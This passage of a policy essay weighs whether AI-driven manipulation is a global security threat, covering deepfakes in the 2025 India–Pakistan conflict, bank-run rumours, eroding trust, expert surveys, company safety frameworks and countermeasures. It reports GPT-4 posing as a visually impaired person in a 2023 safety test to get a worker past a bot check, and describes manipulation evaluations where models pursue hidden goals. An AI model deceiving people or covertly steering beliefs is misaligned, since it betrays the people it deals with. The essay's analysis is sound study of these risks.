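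That choice is the main weakness of the argument. Many of the well-known panics concerned children's entertainment. Wagman is concerned with people who deliberately use a medium against a population, and the record of such use is worse. Radio helped the Nazis in their last contested election and, if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, drew about 51,000 people into the genocide in Rwanda. Alarm about radio would have been correct in Germany and Rwanda, though exaggerated in most other countries. The difference was who controlled the stations and what they wanted, so a medium's history in peaceful democracies is a poor guide to what it can do elsewhere.

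Rwanda also shows that a threat doesn't have to be new to be grave. Radio broadcasting was about seventy years old in 1994, and many of the killers used machetes and clubs. If AI manipulation could contribute to violence on that scale, the fact that radio had already done so wouldn't make it less dangerous.

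## When manipulation becomes a global security threat

Premise 5 is that AI manipulation could do harm severe and widespread enough to be a global security issue in its own right. People who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about this premise if they mean different things by "threat", "security" and "global".

### Threat, vulnerability and risk

A threat is someone or something that could cause harm. If it is a person or a group, security planners ask about both intentions and means. A vulnerability is a weakness that would let the harm happen. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, judge vulnerability by how much someone depends on or deals with AI systems, and by how badly the harm would hurt them. Risk combines threat and vulnerability with the size of the harm:

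risk = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does.

Suppose hostile groups try to start a financial panic 20 times a year, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and a success would cost £5 billion. The expected loss is £100 million a year. If better defences cut the chance of success to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to £10 million, although the threat is unchanged. Wagman writes mostly about what hostile actors could do with AI, which helps to establish a threat but gives little evidence of how hard their targets are to hurt.

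It also matters whose security is at stake. A state is secure if it can defend its territory and keep governing. A society is secure if its institutions work and its members can settle their disputes peacefully. For humanity, security means survival and the ability to recover from disasters. These kinds of security can conflict. A government that fills social media with fake praise for itself may strengthen its own position while leaving its citizens less able to hold it to account.

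"Global" could mean that the tools are available everywhere, that the harm crosses borders, or that the harm is on a world scale. AI manipulation tools are available everywhere, but so is email spam. The harm also crosses borders, as when a Russia-linked group tried to influence a Senate race in Texas, but few people would call the fake videos of James Talarico a danger to the world. Premise 5 requires something closer to harm on a world scale, such as a war between major states, a banking collapse that spreads across countries, or a failure to contain a pandemic. The label matters because presenting an issue as a threat to survival can help justify exceptional measures.

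### Epistemic security

Some researchers think the main danger is to a society's ability to know what is going on. Seger, Avin and colleagues call this ability epistemic security in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020). A society has epistemic security if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. In such a society, people can form reliable beliefs and act on them together.

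When a river is about to flood, for example, engineers measure the water, an agency issues a warning, broadcasters pass it on, and residents decide whether to believe it. If any of these steps fails, people stay in their homes. The internet can be full of nonsense about the flood without much damage, as long as residents hear and trust the warning. GFMD's *Epistemic security*, a guide from a network of media development groups, therefore distinguishes epistemic security from information integrity, which concerns the quality of the content.

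*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* identifies four pressures on epistemic security. Adversaries and "blunderers" can interfere with decisions more easily than before. There is so much information that people can easily miss important messages. People quickly form lasting communities that reject unwelcome information. It has also become harder to judge which sources to trust. Deliberate manipulation is only part of this list, and the report appeared two years before ChatGPT, so AI may have worsened these problems but did not create them.

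International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* argues that the world is more epistemically secure than ever in its access to good information. Scientists can develop vaccines against diseases that used to kill huge numbers of people, and officials can tell almost everyone about them within hours. The article adds that this only helps if people respond to good information.

### A method of assessment

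To find out whether a particular kind of manipulation is a global security threat, an analyst can ask five questions:

1. Who would do it, and what would they gain?
2. What can they do with the AI available to them?
3. Can they reach the people whose reaction matters?
4. How vulnerable are those people and the institutions they rely on?
5. How bad would the result be, for whom, and for how long?

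The actor can also be an AI system. In a safety test published in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 posed as a person with poor eyesight so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

The answers describe a series of steps, and the harm happens only if every step occurs. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about larger catastrophes. They argue that the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole series.

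Three further tests help to decide whether a serious risk is also a distinct one. The marginal risk test compares the danger with what the same people could do without AI. The independent path test is whether manipulation could cause severe harm without any other danger present. The separate countermeasures test is whether manipulation needs defences that a country wouldn't otherwise want.

A false shout of "fire" in a crowded theatre shows why the last two tests can have different results. The shout can get people killed even though nothing is burning, so it has its own path to harm. But wide exits and calm ushers protect the audience in a real fire too, so most of the countermeasures are the same.

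### A faked statement between nuclear powers

The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 partly tests Wagman's example of a leader whose faked remarks bring two countries close to war. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) recounts that India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May in response to a terrorist attack that it blamed on Pakistan. The two countries, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft.

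During the fighting, a deepfake video appeared to show the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that Pakistan had lost two fighter jets. Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* matched the footage to a press conference from December 2024, and a detection tool rated the audio as 99 percent likely to be AI-generated but the footage as mostly real. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* instead traced the real footage to a press conference held the week of the fighting. Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) reports that the video was shared nearly 700,000 times on X, a number so high that it may count views rather than shares. Several Indian news organisations, including the large broadcaster NDTV, ran the story, and some later deleted their reports.

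For such a fake to cause a nuclear war, each of these steps has to happen:

| Step | What happened in May 2025 | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a convincing fake | It happened | Very little, since the tools are widely available |
| The fake spreads | It happened, with the help of news outlets | Editors who check before they publish |
| Leaders believe it, or their public does and demands action | Some of the public probably believed it; no public evidence that leaders did | Radar, intelligence reports, a call to the other side |
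| Leaders act before anyone corrects it | No public evidence | A rule that requires a second source |
| The other side retaliates, and the fighting becomes nuclear | It did not happen | Diplomacy, fear of the consequences |

The fake got through the first two steps easily and seems to have failed at the third or fourth. This is only modestly reassuring, because the Indian government could check the false claim. Its air force knew whether its pilots and missile crews had reported hitting anything. A fake in which a general announced an imminent attack would be harder to check, since radar can't detect intentions. The false admission may also have reduced pressure for war in India, where people could take it as a victory.

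A second deepfake from the same week, in which Donald Trump appeared to say that he would "destroy Pakistan", was much closer to Wagman's scenario. Indian fact-checkers quickly debunked it, and according to Bellingcat it had minimal impact. A threat from a US president ought to be more alarming than the fake admission of two lost aircraft, but it was less believable and easy for any journalist to check. The fake admission fitted what many Indians hoped to hear, and reliable information about aircraft losses was scarce. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the two governments made conflicting claims about those losses, and Pakistan denied having lost any aircraft. Indians therefore already had reason to doubt Pakistan when it denied the video.

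The video's spread also shows that the actor need not be an enemy government. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) quotes an account, The Jaipur Dialogues, that urged its followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false", and to "let panic spread across the border". Meanwhile, Pakistani accounts posted made-up reports of attacks on Indian military sites. People like these can escalate a crisis without planning to, and a government can't order them to stop as it could its own agents.

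Corrections came quickly by the usual standards. At least one X user identified the general's video as AI-made on 8 May. By early afternoon the next day, Chatterjee (2025) had published confirmation from Hany Farid, a forensic expert at Berkeley, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*. But a government that believed an attack was under way could not wait a day, so its leaders would have to rely on their own sources.

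The remaining risk could still matter because the harm would be so great. Suppose that leaders in a crisis have a 2 percent chance of believing a convincing fake and, if they believe it, a 5 percent chance of acting before they check it. Suppose also that the resulting fighting has a 5 percent chance of becoming nuclear. The chance of nuclear war from the fake is then 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. If such a war killed 10 million people, the expected number of deaths per crisis would be 500. If each of the three chances were twice as high, it would be 4,000. These figures are all invented, and one crisis without a disaster can't show whether the true chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

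AI's marginal contribution is easier to judge, at least for May 2025. Much of the false material needed no AI. Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025), an Indian account of Pakistani disinformation, describes a protest against a biogas plant that social media users presented as Sikhs chanting against India, and footage from the war in Sudan that a fake account passed off as the destruction of an Indian airbase. Pakistan's state news agency claimed that India had fired ballistic missiles at Amritsar, one of India's own cities. AI added the ability to make a particular general appear to say things he had not said. This mattered because a statement by a named official carries an authority that old footage lacks, but it was one part of a much larger body of falsehoods.

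The scenario can lead to severe harm only if two armed states are already close to war. Some countermeasures are old, such as direct lines between military commanders, which help with any misunderstanding. But governments have a new reason to agree on how to authenticate each other's public statements.

### Rumours and a bank run

A bank keeps only part of its customers' money ready to pay out and lends or invests the rest. If too many customers withdraw at once, it has to sell assets quickly at a loss, which can ruin even a sound bank. A customer who knows the bank is sound may still be wise to withdraw if she expects others to. This makes banks unusually vulnerable to synthetic consensus, because customers' beliefs about what others will do can be enough to ruin one.

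Suppose a rumour reaches 20 percent of a bank's customers, and 5 percent of those move their money. The bank loses about 1 percent of its deposits, which it can easily pay. But some of the remaining customers will notice and leave too. If each departure prompts r others, the total loss is

1 percent / (1 − r).

If r is 0.5, the bank loses 2 percent of its deposits. If r is 0.9, it loses 10 percent, and if r is 1 or more, the run continues until something stops it. Persuading twice as many people at the start doubles the loss, but raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five. Hundreds of fake customers claiming to be queuing outside a branch could therefore do more damage than a more persuasive argument about the bank's finances.

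False reports of attacks can briefly move stock markets. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. US shares lost about $136 billion within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter, helped by an account posing as part of the news company Bloomberg. The main US share index fell by about 0.3 percent, roughly a third of the fall in 2013, and soon recovered.

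A sentence that anyone could have typed caused a larger fall than the synthetic picture did, because it appeared on a stolen account that traders trusted. The quick recovery in both cases may not show what would happen in a bank run. When a false report lowers a share price, buyers have an immediate reason to push it back up, but depositors who have moved their savings to another bank have no such reason to return.

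The most direct evidence on deposits comes from 2025 British research by Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, which work on disinformation and communications. The researchers used AI to create false stories and jokes suggesting that customers' money was not safe, and showed them to people with UK bank accounts. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 percent said they were somewhat likely to. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits.

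The estimate is hard to believe. If advertising costs £5 per thousand views, £10 buys 2,000 views, and each view would have to move £500. Survey participants look at what researchers show them and answer a question, but moving an account takes effort and gives people time to reconsider. If the estimate were accurate, a criminal could bet against a bank's shares and then bring the bank down for a few thousand pounds, so bank runs would be common. They are rare, which suggests that the true effect is many times smaller. The study is better evidence that false stories about a bank can worry people than of how many would move their money.

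Planners also take the possibility seriously. Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* opens with an imagined bank panic, one of several scenarios that experts developed in workshops run by the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research centre. Such workshops can reveal weak points in a response, but not how likely the crisis is.

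The attack could fail at several points. Most customers may never see the rumour, or may see the bank's denial at the same time. Deposit insurance gives people with ordinary balances little reason to run, so an attacker would mainly need to frighten businesses and wealthy customers, who have more advisers and better information. If a run starts anyway, the central bank can lend the bank enough to pay everyone. The panic would threaten global security only if it spread to other banks and countries faster than central banks could respond. That is most likely when many banks are already weak, and true reports could then start the panic too.

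Of the three scenarios, a bank run comes closest to having an independent path to harm, because a false belief that a healthy bank is failing can make it fail. The case for separate countermeasures is much weaker, since deposit insurance and emergency lending work against a panic whatever started it. AI probably adds some marginal risk, because a small group can now pose as hundreds of different frightened customers, but nobody has measured how much.

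### The slow loss of trust

The third scenario might have no single date, unlike a war or a bank run, because trust in election authorities, courts and health advice could wear away over years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes such "epistemic erosion" as the joint effect of many systems, none of which does fundamental damage alone. As it becomes harder to tell true from false, people may stop trying, which the paper calls epistemic learned helplessness. Trust can then fall further, because people have the least trust in fact-checkers and official sources when they most need them.

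Ferrara distinguishes two ways this could go wrong. People could become credulous and believe convincing fakes, or become cynical and believe nothing, including genuine evidence. A society that teaches everyone to suspect fakes could avoid credulity but end up with cynicism. Either way, everyone spends more time and money establishing what happened, which he calls an "epistemic tax".

Some of the damage can happen without lies or fake accounts. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a public consultation that checks the identity of everyone who takes part. Each submission is from a real person, but many people have used AI to write theirs. Even though nobody has deceived them, officials may then misread what the public wants, as legislators may when they receive machine-written letters.

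This makes it hard to say who would act. Some hostile governments would like to see trust decline in rival countries, but much of the pressure comes from students, advertisers, campaigners and companies who use AI for their own purposes and don't want that. To that extent, the scenario describes a hazard like pollution rather than manipulation.

For fakes to undermine institutions, people also have to encounter or hear about many of them, lose confidence in their own judgement, and then withdraw trust from honest institutions as well as dishonest ones. They might instead rely more on a court or newspaper they know, because unknown sources have become riskier. Trust also depends on how institutions behave. A health agency that gives poor advice loses trust even without AI, but it may keep that trust if it corrects its mistakes openly. People who distrust an institution often still obey it,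 as when a voter doubts the count but accepts the result.

But a small loss can matter a great deal when a system is near a threshold. If each person with a disease would infect R others in a population where nobody is immune, then a share of 1 − 1/R must be immune to stop it spreading. For measles, R is about 15, so about 93 percent of people must be immune. A fall in immunity from 95 to 92 percent therefore allows outbreaks, whereas a fall from 80 to 77 percent enlarges outbreaks that were already possible. Elections may have similar thresholds. A country can function when a tenth of its voters are convinced that the count was false, but perhaps not when half of them and part of the army are convinced of it.

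*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how this kind of harm could contribute to a catastrophe. It distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden disaster, such as the loss of control over a very powerful AI system. An accumulative risk consists of smaller harms, including epistemic insecurity, that weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. The idea of accumulative risk is coherent but difficult to test before a collapse, because harms that are building toward one can look tolerable for years.

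Of the three scenarios, the slow loss of trust could therefore do the widest harm, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Trust in many institutions was under strain long before generative AI, and no study has isolated AI's share of any decline, so how much risk AI adds is unknown.

### Threat multiplier or distinct threat

A fake statement is dangerous when two states are already close to war, a rumour does the most damage when the banking system is weak, and distrust of health advice kills the most people during an epidemic. These cases support the view that AI manipulation is a threat multiplier, meaning that it makes other threats worse but cannot cause severe harm on its own. RTLM's broadcasts in Rwanda fit this pattern, since they supported militias and leaders who were already prepared to kill. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat disorder in the supply of information as something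 that can amplify other failures.

Those who hold the opposing view point out that every response to a danger depends on shared information. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), by one of the researchers behind the 2020 report, argues that a society might know how to save the world and still fail because too few people believed the right sources. If so, damage to epistemic security is itself a threat to global security, since it weakens defences against pandemics, climate change and every other danger at once. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues extend the argument to AI, saying that if AI weakens the institutions that regulate it, those institutions will be less able to deal with more dangerous systems later.

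Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, makes the case more precisely. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.) She argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising, because it has to prepare for and respond to more demanding crises. Her argument doesn't depend on current epistemic security being especially poor, or on the threats to it getting much worse. A country could be as well informed as it was thirty years ago and still fall short.

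This is a good reason to care about epistemic security, but it gives Wagman only limited support. It would hold even if AI made no difference to propaganda. Seger also counts polarisation and distrust of experts as epistemic threats, and these have many causes. To connect Seger's argument to AI manipulation, someone would have to show that AI lowers epistemic security enough to matter.

Part of the dispute is over whether to call manipulation a distinct threat or a threat multiplier. Suppose a society faces ten unrelated dangers, each expected to cause 1,000 deaths a year, and manipulation weakens the response to each so that the danger kills 20 percent more people. Manipulation then adds 2,000 deaths a year, twice the original toll of any single danger, even though it kills no one directly. If it weakened only one response, it would add 200. A multiplier can therefore deserve more or less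 attention from policymakers than a distinct threat, depending on how many responses it weakens and by how much.

The claim that manipulation is a distinct threat is strongest when judged by whether it needs separate countermeasures. Health ministries prepare for epidemics, central banks for bank runs, and defence ministries for war. Each will protect its own communications, but none is responsible for keeping courts, newsrooms, platforms and election authorities trustworthy for all of them. If that work is needed, governments have to assign it separately. This argument is about how governments divide their work, so it can hold even if manipulation never causes a catastrophe on its own.

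### What AI experts expect

In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published a survey of expert opinion on AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global breakdown of truth and trust.

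"False or misleading information" ranked fifth for severity, behind dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. The experts gave it a 12.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 18.1) if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks. But the survey defined this category as information that AI systems generate or spread *inadvertently*, such as a voting deadline that a chatbot invents, so it excludes most of what Wagman describes.

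Deliberate campaigns fell under a separate category, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which also included spying and censorship. When all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, 22.1 percent picked this category and 21.6 percent picked the loss of a shared picture of reality. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent) and the concentration of power (23.5 percent) were picked more often. If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent, so these are clear concerns but far from a consensus.

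The experts were more hopeful when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective measures. Even then, all 24 risks had more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and five had more than a 10 percent chance. None of those five was primarily about information. The broad category of dangerous capabilities, at 12 percent, includes persuasion and manipulation, but also weapons design and attacks on computer systems, so the share due to manipulation is unknown.

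These percentages are probably too high to take literally. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the outcomes are likely to be related. They describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

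The written comments show another problem. One expert justified a pessimistic view of false information by citing the cost of scams, which had a separate category. The same expert gave the threshold for catastrophe as $20 billion, when the scale said $100 billion. Another thought that more misinformation could do only limited harm, because people already know little and believe false things from ordinary media.

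The survey also can't show whether manipulation multiplies other threats, because its categories overlap and interact, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. An expert who expects AI disinformation to make a pandemic deadlier has to decide whether to count the extra deaths under disinformation, so two experts who foresee the same events could score disinformation very differently.

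## Official classifications, countermeasures and their costs

How an institution classifies AI manipulation determines who has to test for it and what happens if the results are bad. AI companies and governments disagree about the classification, and OpenAI has classified it in two different ways.

### Company frameworks

OpenAI's first framework for catastrophic risks, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the old definition of the "critical" level, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

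The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a category. The company argued that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

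OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. It doesn't explain how persuasion does on each, but the evidence allows a rough assessment:

| OpenAI's criterion | How AI manipulation does |
|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path leads to severe harm | Faked statements and bank runs offer paths, but several steps have to go wrong |
| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for harm | Tests measure shifts in opinion, which may not even predict who signs a petition |
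| Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's threshold | Only in extreme cases, such as a war |
| Net new: the same actor could not do it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Weak for states, stronger for small groups and for owners of popular chatbots |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | A nuclear crisis would qualify, but a slow loss of trust might not |

This is a reasonable case against tracking persuasion in the same way as biological weapons, but a weaker case for removing it altogether. OpenAI also has "research categories" for risks that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it could have moved persuasion there, as it did with nuclear weapons.

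OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. It lists harmful manipulation, explicitly including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also sets a much lower bar for harm, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But OpenAI defines three levels of danger for each of the other risks and none for manipulation, which it calls "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release will usually work better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations that use ChatGPT, but not for those that use open models.

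Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still calls the level exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

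Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for this level. It recruited 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers compared changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than the previous model, and it fell far short of the level that would trigger a closer review. However, with at most a few hundred people per model, the study could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points in the share of people who signed the petition.

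A larger study by the same company comes closer to separating manipulation from honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. In another, it also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent facts. The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and results differed between countries and subjects. So a company can't judge how dangerous a model is just by counting manipulative sentences in its transcripts, or assume that a result from Britain holds in India.

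xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, in the same chapter as weapons and cyberattacks. Google's definition, however, covers changes "over the course of interactions with the model", which leaves out crowds of fake accounts. The company tests that come closest to Wagman's claim therefore don't measure combined capacity at all.

### Governments and international bodies

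The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce. It defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act bans manipulative AI practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

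The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. It classifies influence and manipulation as malicious use, along with crime and cyberattacks. It finds that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread.

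Much of this disagreement comes from different thresholds, so the two classifications are compatible. European law counts serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as systemic risks, while under OpenAI's framework severity depends on deaths and economic damage.

The United States has meanwhile dismantled much of its defense against foreign influence. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the government's cybersecurity agency put on leave staff who worked on election disinformation. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, which he accused of censoring Americans. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core functions elsewhere.

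The government cited censorship and duplicated work as its reasons, so these closures aren't evidence that it had found the threat to be small. US intelligence agencies later judged foreign efforts in the 2026 midterms to be minimal, but that finding is weaker evidence if the closures left fewer people looking for them.

American law also leaves gaps. As The Regulatory Review explains, the Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write binding rules on AI content, and its authority covers candidates and their agents but not foreign governments. Several states require bots to identify themselves, but in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including these. Constitutional protection of anonymous political speech would limit any federal law that replaced them. In the EU, by contrast, large platforms must assess the risk of coordinated manipulation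 every year and give approved researchers access to data.

### Detecting coordination

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search live traffic continuously for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, with public audits of the results. Detection would be based on behaviour rather than opinions, so no official would have to decide what is true.

Even a good detector will make many mistakes when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to AI swarms, and its detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but also flags 1 percent of real people. It flags 4,500 fakes and 9,950 real people, so more than two thirds of the flagged accounts are real. If it flagged only 0.1 percent of real people, about 82 percent of the flagged accounts would be fake. A platform could use the first detector to choose accounts to review, but shouldn't ban anyone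 on its result alone.

Attackers will also learn to imitate real movements. Schroeder and colleagues accept this and aim to make operations costlier and riskier rather than stop them all. They suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms and giving users optional "AI shields" that label or hide suspicious posts. But a swarm could manipulate the shields by falsely reporting its opponents.

### Proof of origin and proof of personhood

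Proof-of-origin systems document genuine material rather than search for fakes. Under the C2PA standard, which OpenAI helps steer, a camera or program records how it made a file, along with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. It then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash, which will no longer match the recorded one if someone has altered the file.

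A signature can't show that a scene wasn't staged, and a missing one proves little as long as most genuine files have none. Signatures also get lost. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with such a signature to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice in the description.

Proof of origin would work best for a small number of official sources. If Pakistan's army had digitally signed every statement it released, journalists could have treated the unsigned video of its spokesman as suspect within minutes. Signing requires no cooperation from the forger and no judgement about ordinary users' posts.

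Proof of personhood is meant to limit each person to one or a few accounts. A trusted body checks someone once, for example by passport or iris scan, and issues a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, a platform can confirm that the holder is a person who hasn't already registered, without learning their name. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger identity checks but warn that millions of people online lack identity documents, biometric data can leak, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. They also suggest letting verified people post anonymously, because requiring real names could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

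Prices in the fake-account market suggest how much identity checks can achieve. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge for the text-message verification needed to open an account. The average was about $0.10 for a British number and $4.93 for a Japanese one. At those prices, verifying the 10,000 accounts that IntelEye bought would cost about $1,000 with British numbers and $49,300 with Japanese ones. The Cambridge researchers attribute such differences partly to SIM card prices and registration rules. A fifty-fold price increase could stop a small group but would have little effect on a government.

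### An observatory and a global standard-setter

Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, charities and international bodies. Members would agree on standards of evidence, share data in ways that protect users' privacy, and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could use these reports when deciding on fines or sanctions. An impartial international panel would investigate severe cases that cross borders.

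Nobody has built such a network, so how well it would work is unknown, but similar work has proved vulnerable to political pressure. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online influence campaigns, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations accused it of helping to censor conservatives. A network spread over many countries would be harder to shut down, but it would still depend on platforms for data that they have reasons to withhold.

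Wagman wants a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. The FATF has no army or court, but its members assess one another's laws and practice, and it publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks treat those countries as risky. An International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that countries on the FATF's "grey list" lose capital inflows worth 7.6 percent of GDP on average, which gives them a strong reason to comply. Under Wagman's proposal, independent experts would likewise audit whether countries and companies meet basic standards of AI safety.

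Compliance with anti-money-laundering rules doesn't guarantee that they work, though. Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Two differences also weaken the comparison between money laundering and propaganda. Money launderers usually need a licensed bank, whereas a propagandist can download a model that no authority can recall. Launderers are also mostly private criminals, while governments run many influence operations, so some of the main offenders would have to help enforce the rules.

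### AI that corrects false beliefs

The most encouraging evidence for AI as a defence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average compared with a control group, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and none false.

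This effect lasted much better than the political persuasion in other experiments, perhaps because the AI addressed the specific evidence behind each person's belief. Later experiments found a similar effect when people thought they were talking to a human expert, and found that the effect largely disappeared when the model wasn't allowed to use facts. These results support the original explanation, but they aren't fully independent replications because the research teams overlapped.

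The same method can spread conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI model. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version had very similar effects. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced how well it promoted the theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

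Requiring accuracy is a promising safeguard for the large commercial assistants because it makes them less persuasive, and more so when they argue for false claims than for true ones. It does nothing about open models whose operators want them to lie. Chatbots meant to correct false beliefs also have trouble getting people's attention, as propagandists do.

Schroeder and colleagues consider answering manipulation with AI agents that post in the same threads and are clearly labeled to show who runs them. They call this perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, because a government could use it to drown out dissent. They would allow it only with independent oversight, public criteria, and evidence that manipulation is taking place.

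### The case against the security label

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that calling something a security issue changes how people deal with it. Someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state or a way of life. If the audience accepts this, leaders can justify measures that normal politics wouldn't allow, such as secrecy or suspended rights. Buzan and his co-authors call this process securitisation. They study what the label lets people do, whether or not the threat is real, and they generally prefer to handle problems through ordinary debate.

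Wagman's statement that "the stakes are existential" fits the first step. However, she proposes audits, incentives, public education and possibly regulation, all of which an ordinary parliament could approve. These measures can be justified without calling the stakes existential, but other people may use that claim to justify much stronger ones.

In *Channeling Augustus*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Yayboke argues that the United States should use AI agents in offensive influence operations abroad, to choose whom to target and when. He would keep humans in control, ban domestic use and forbid content that encourages harm to civilians. He is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest.

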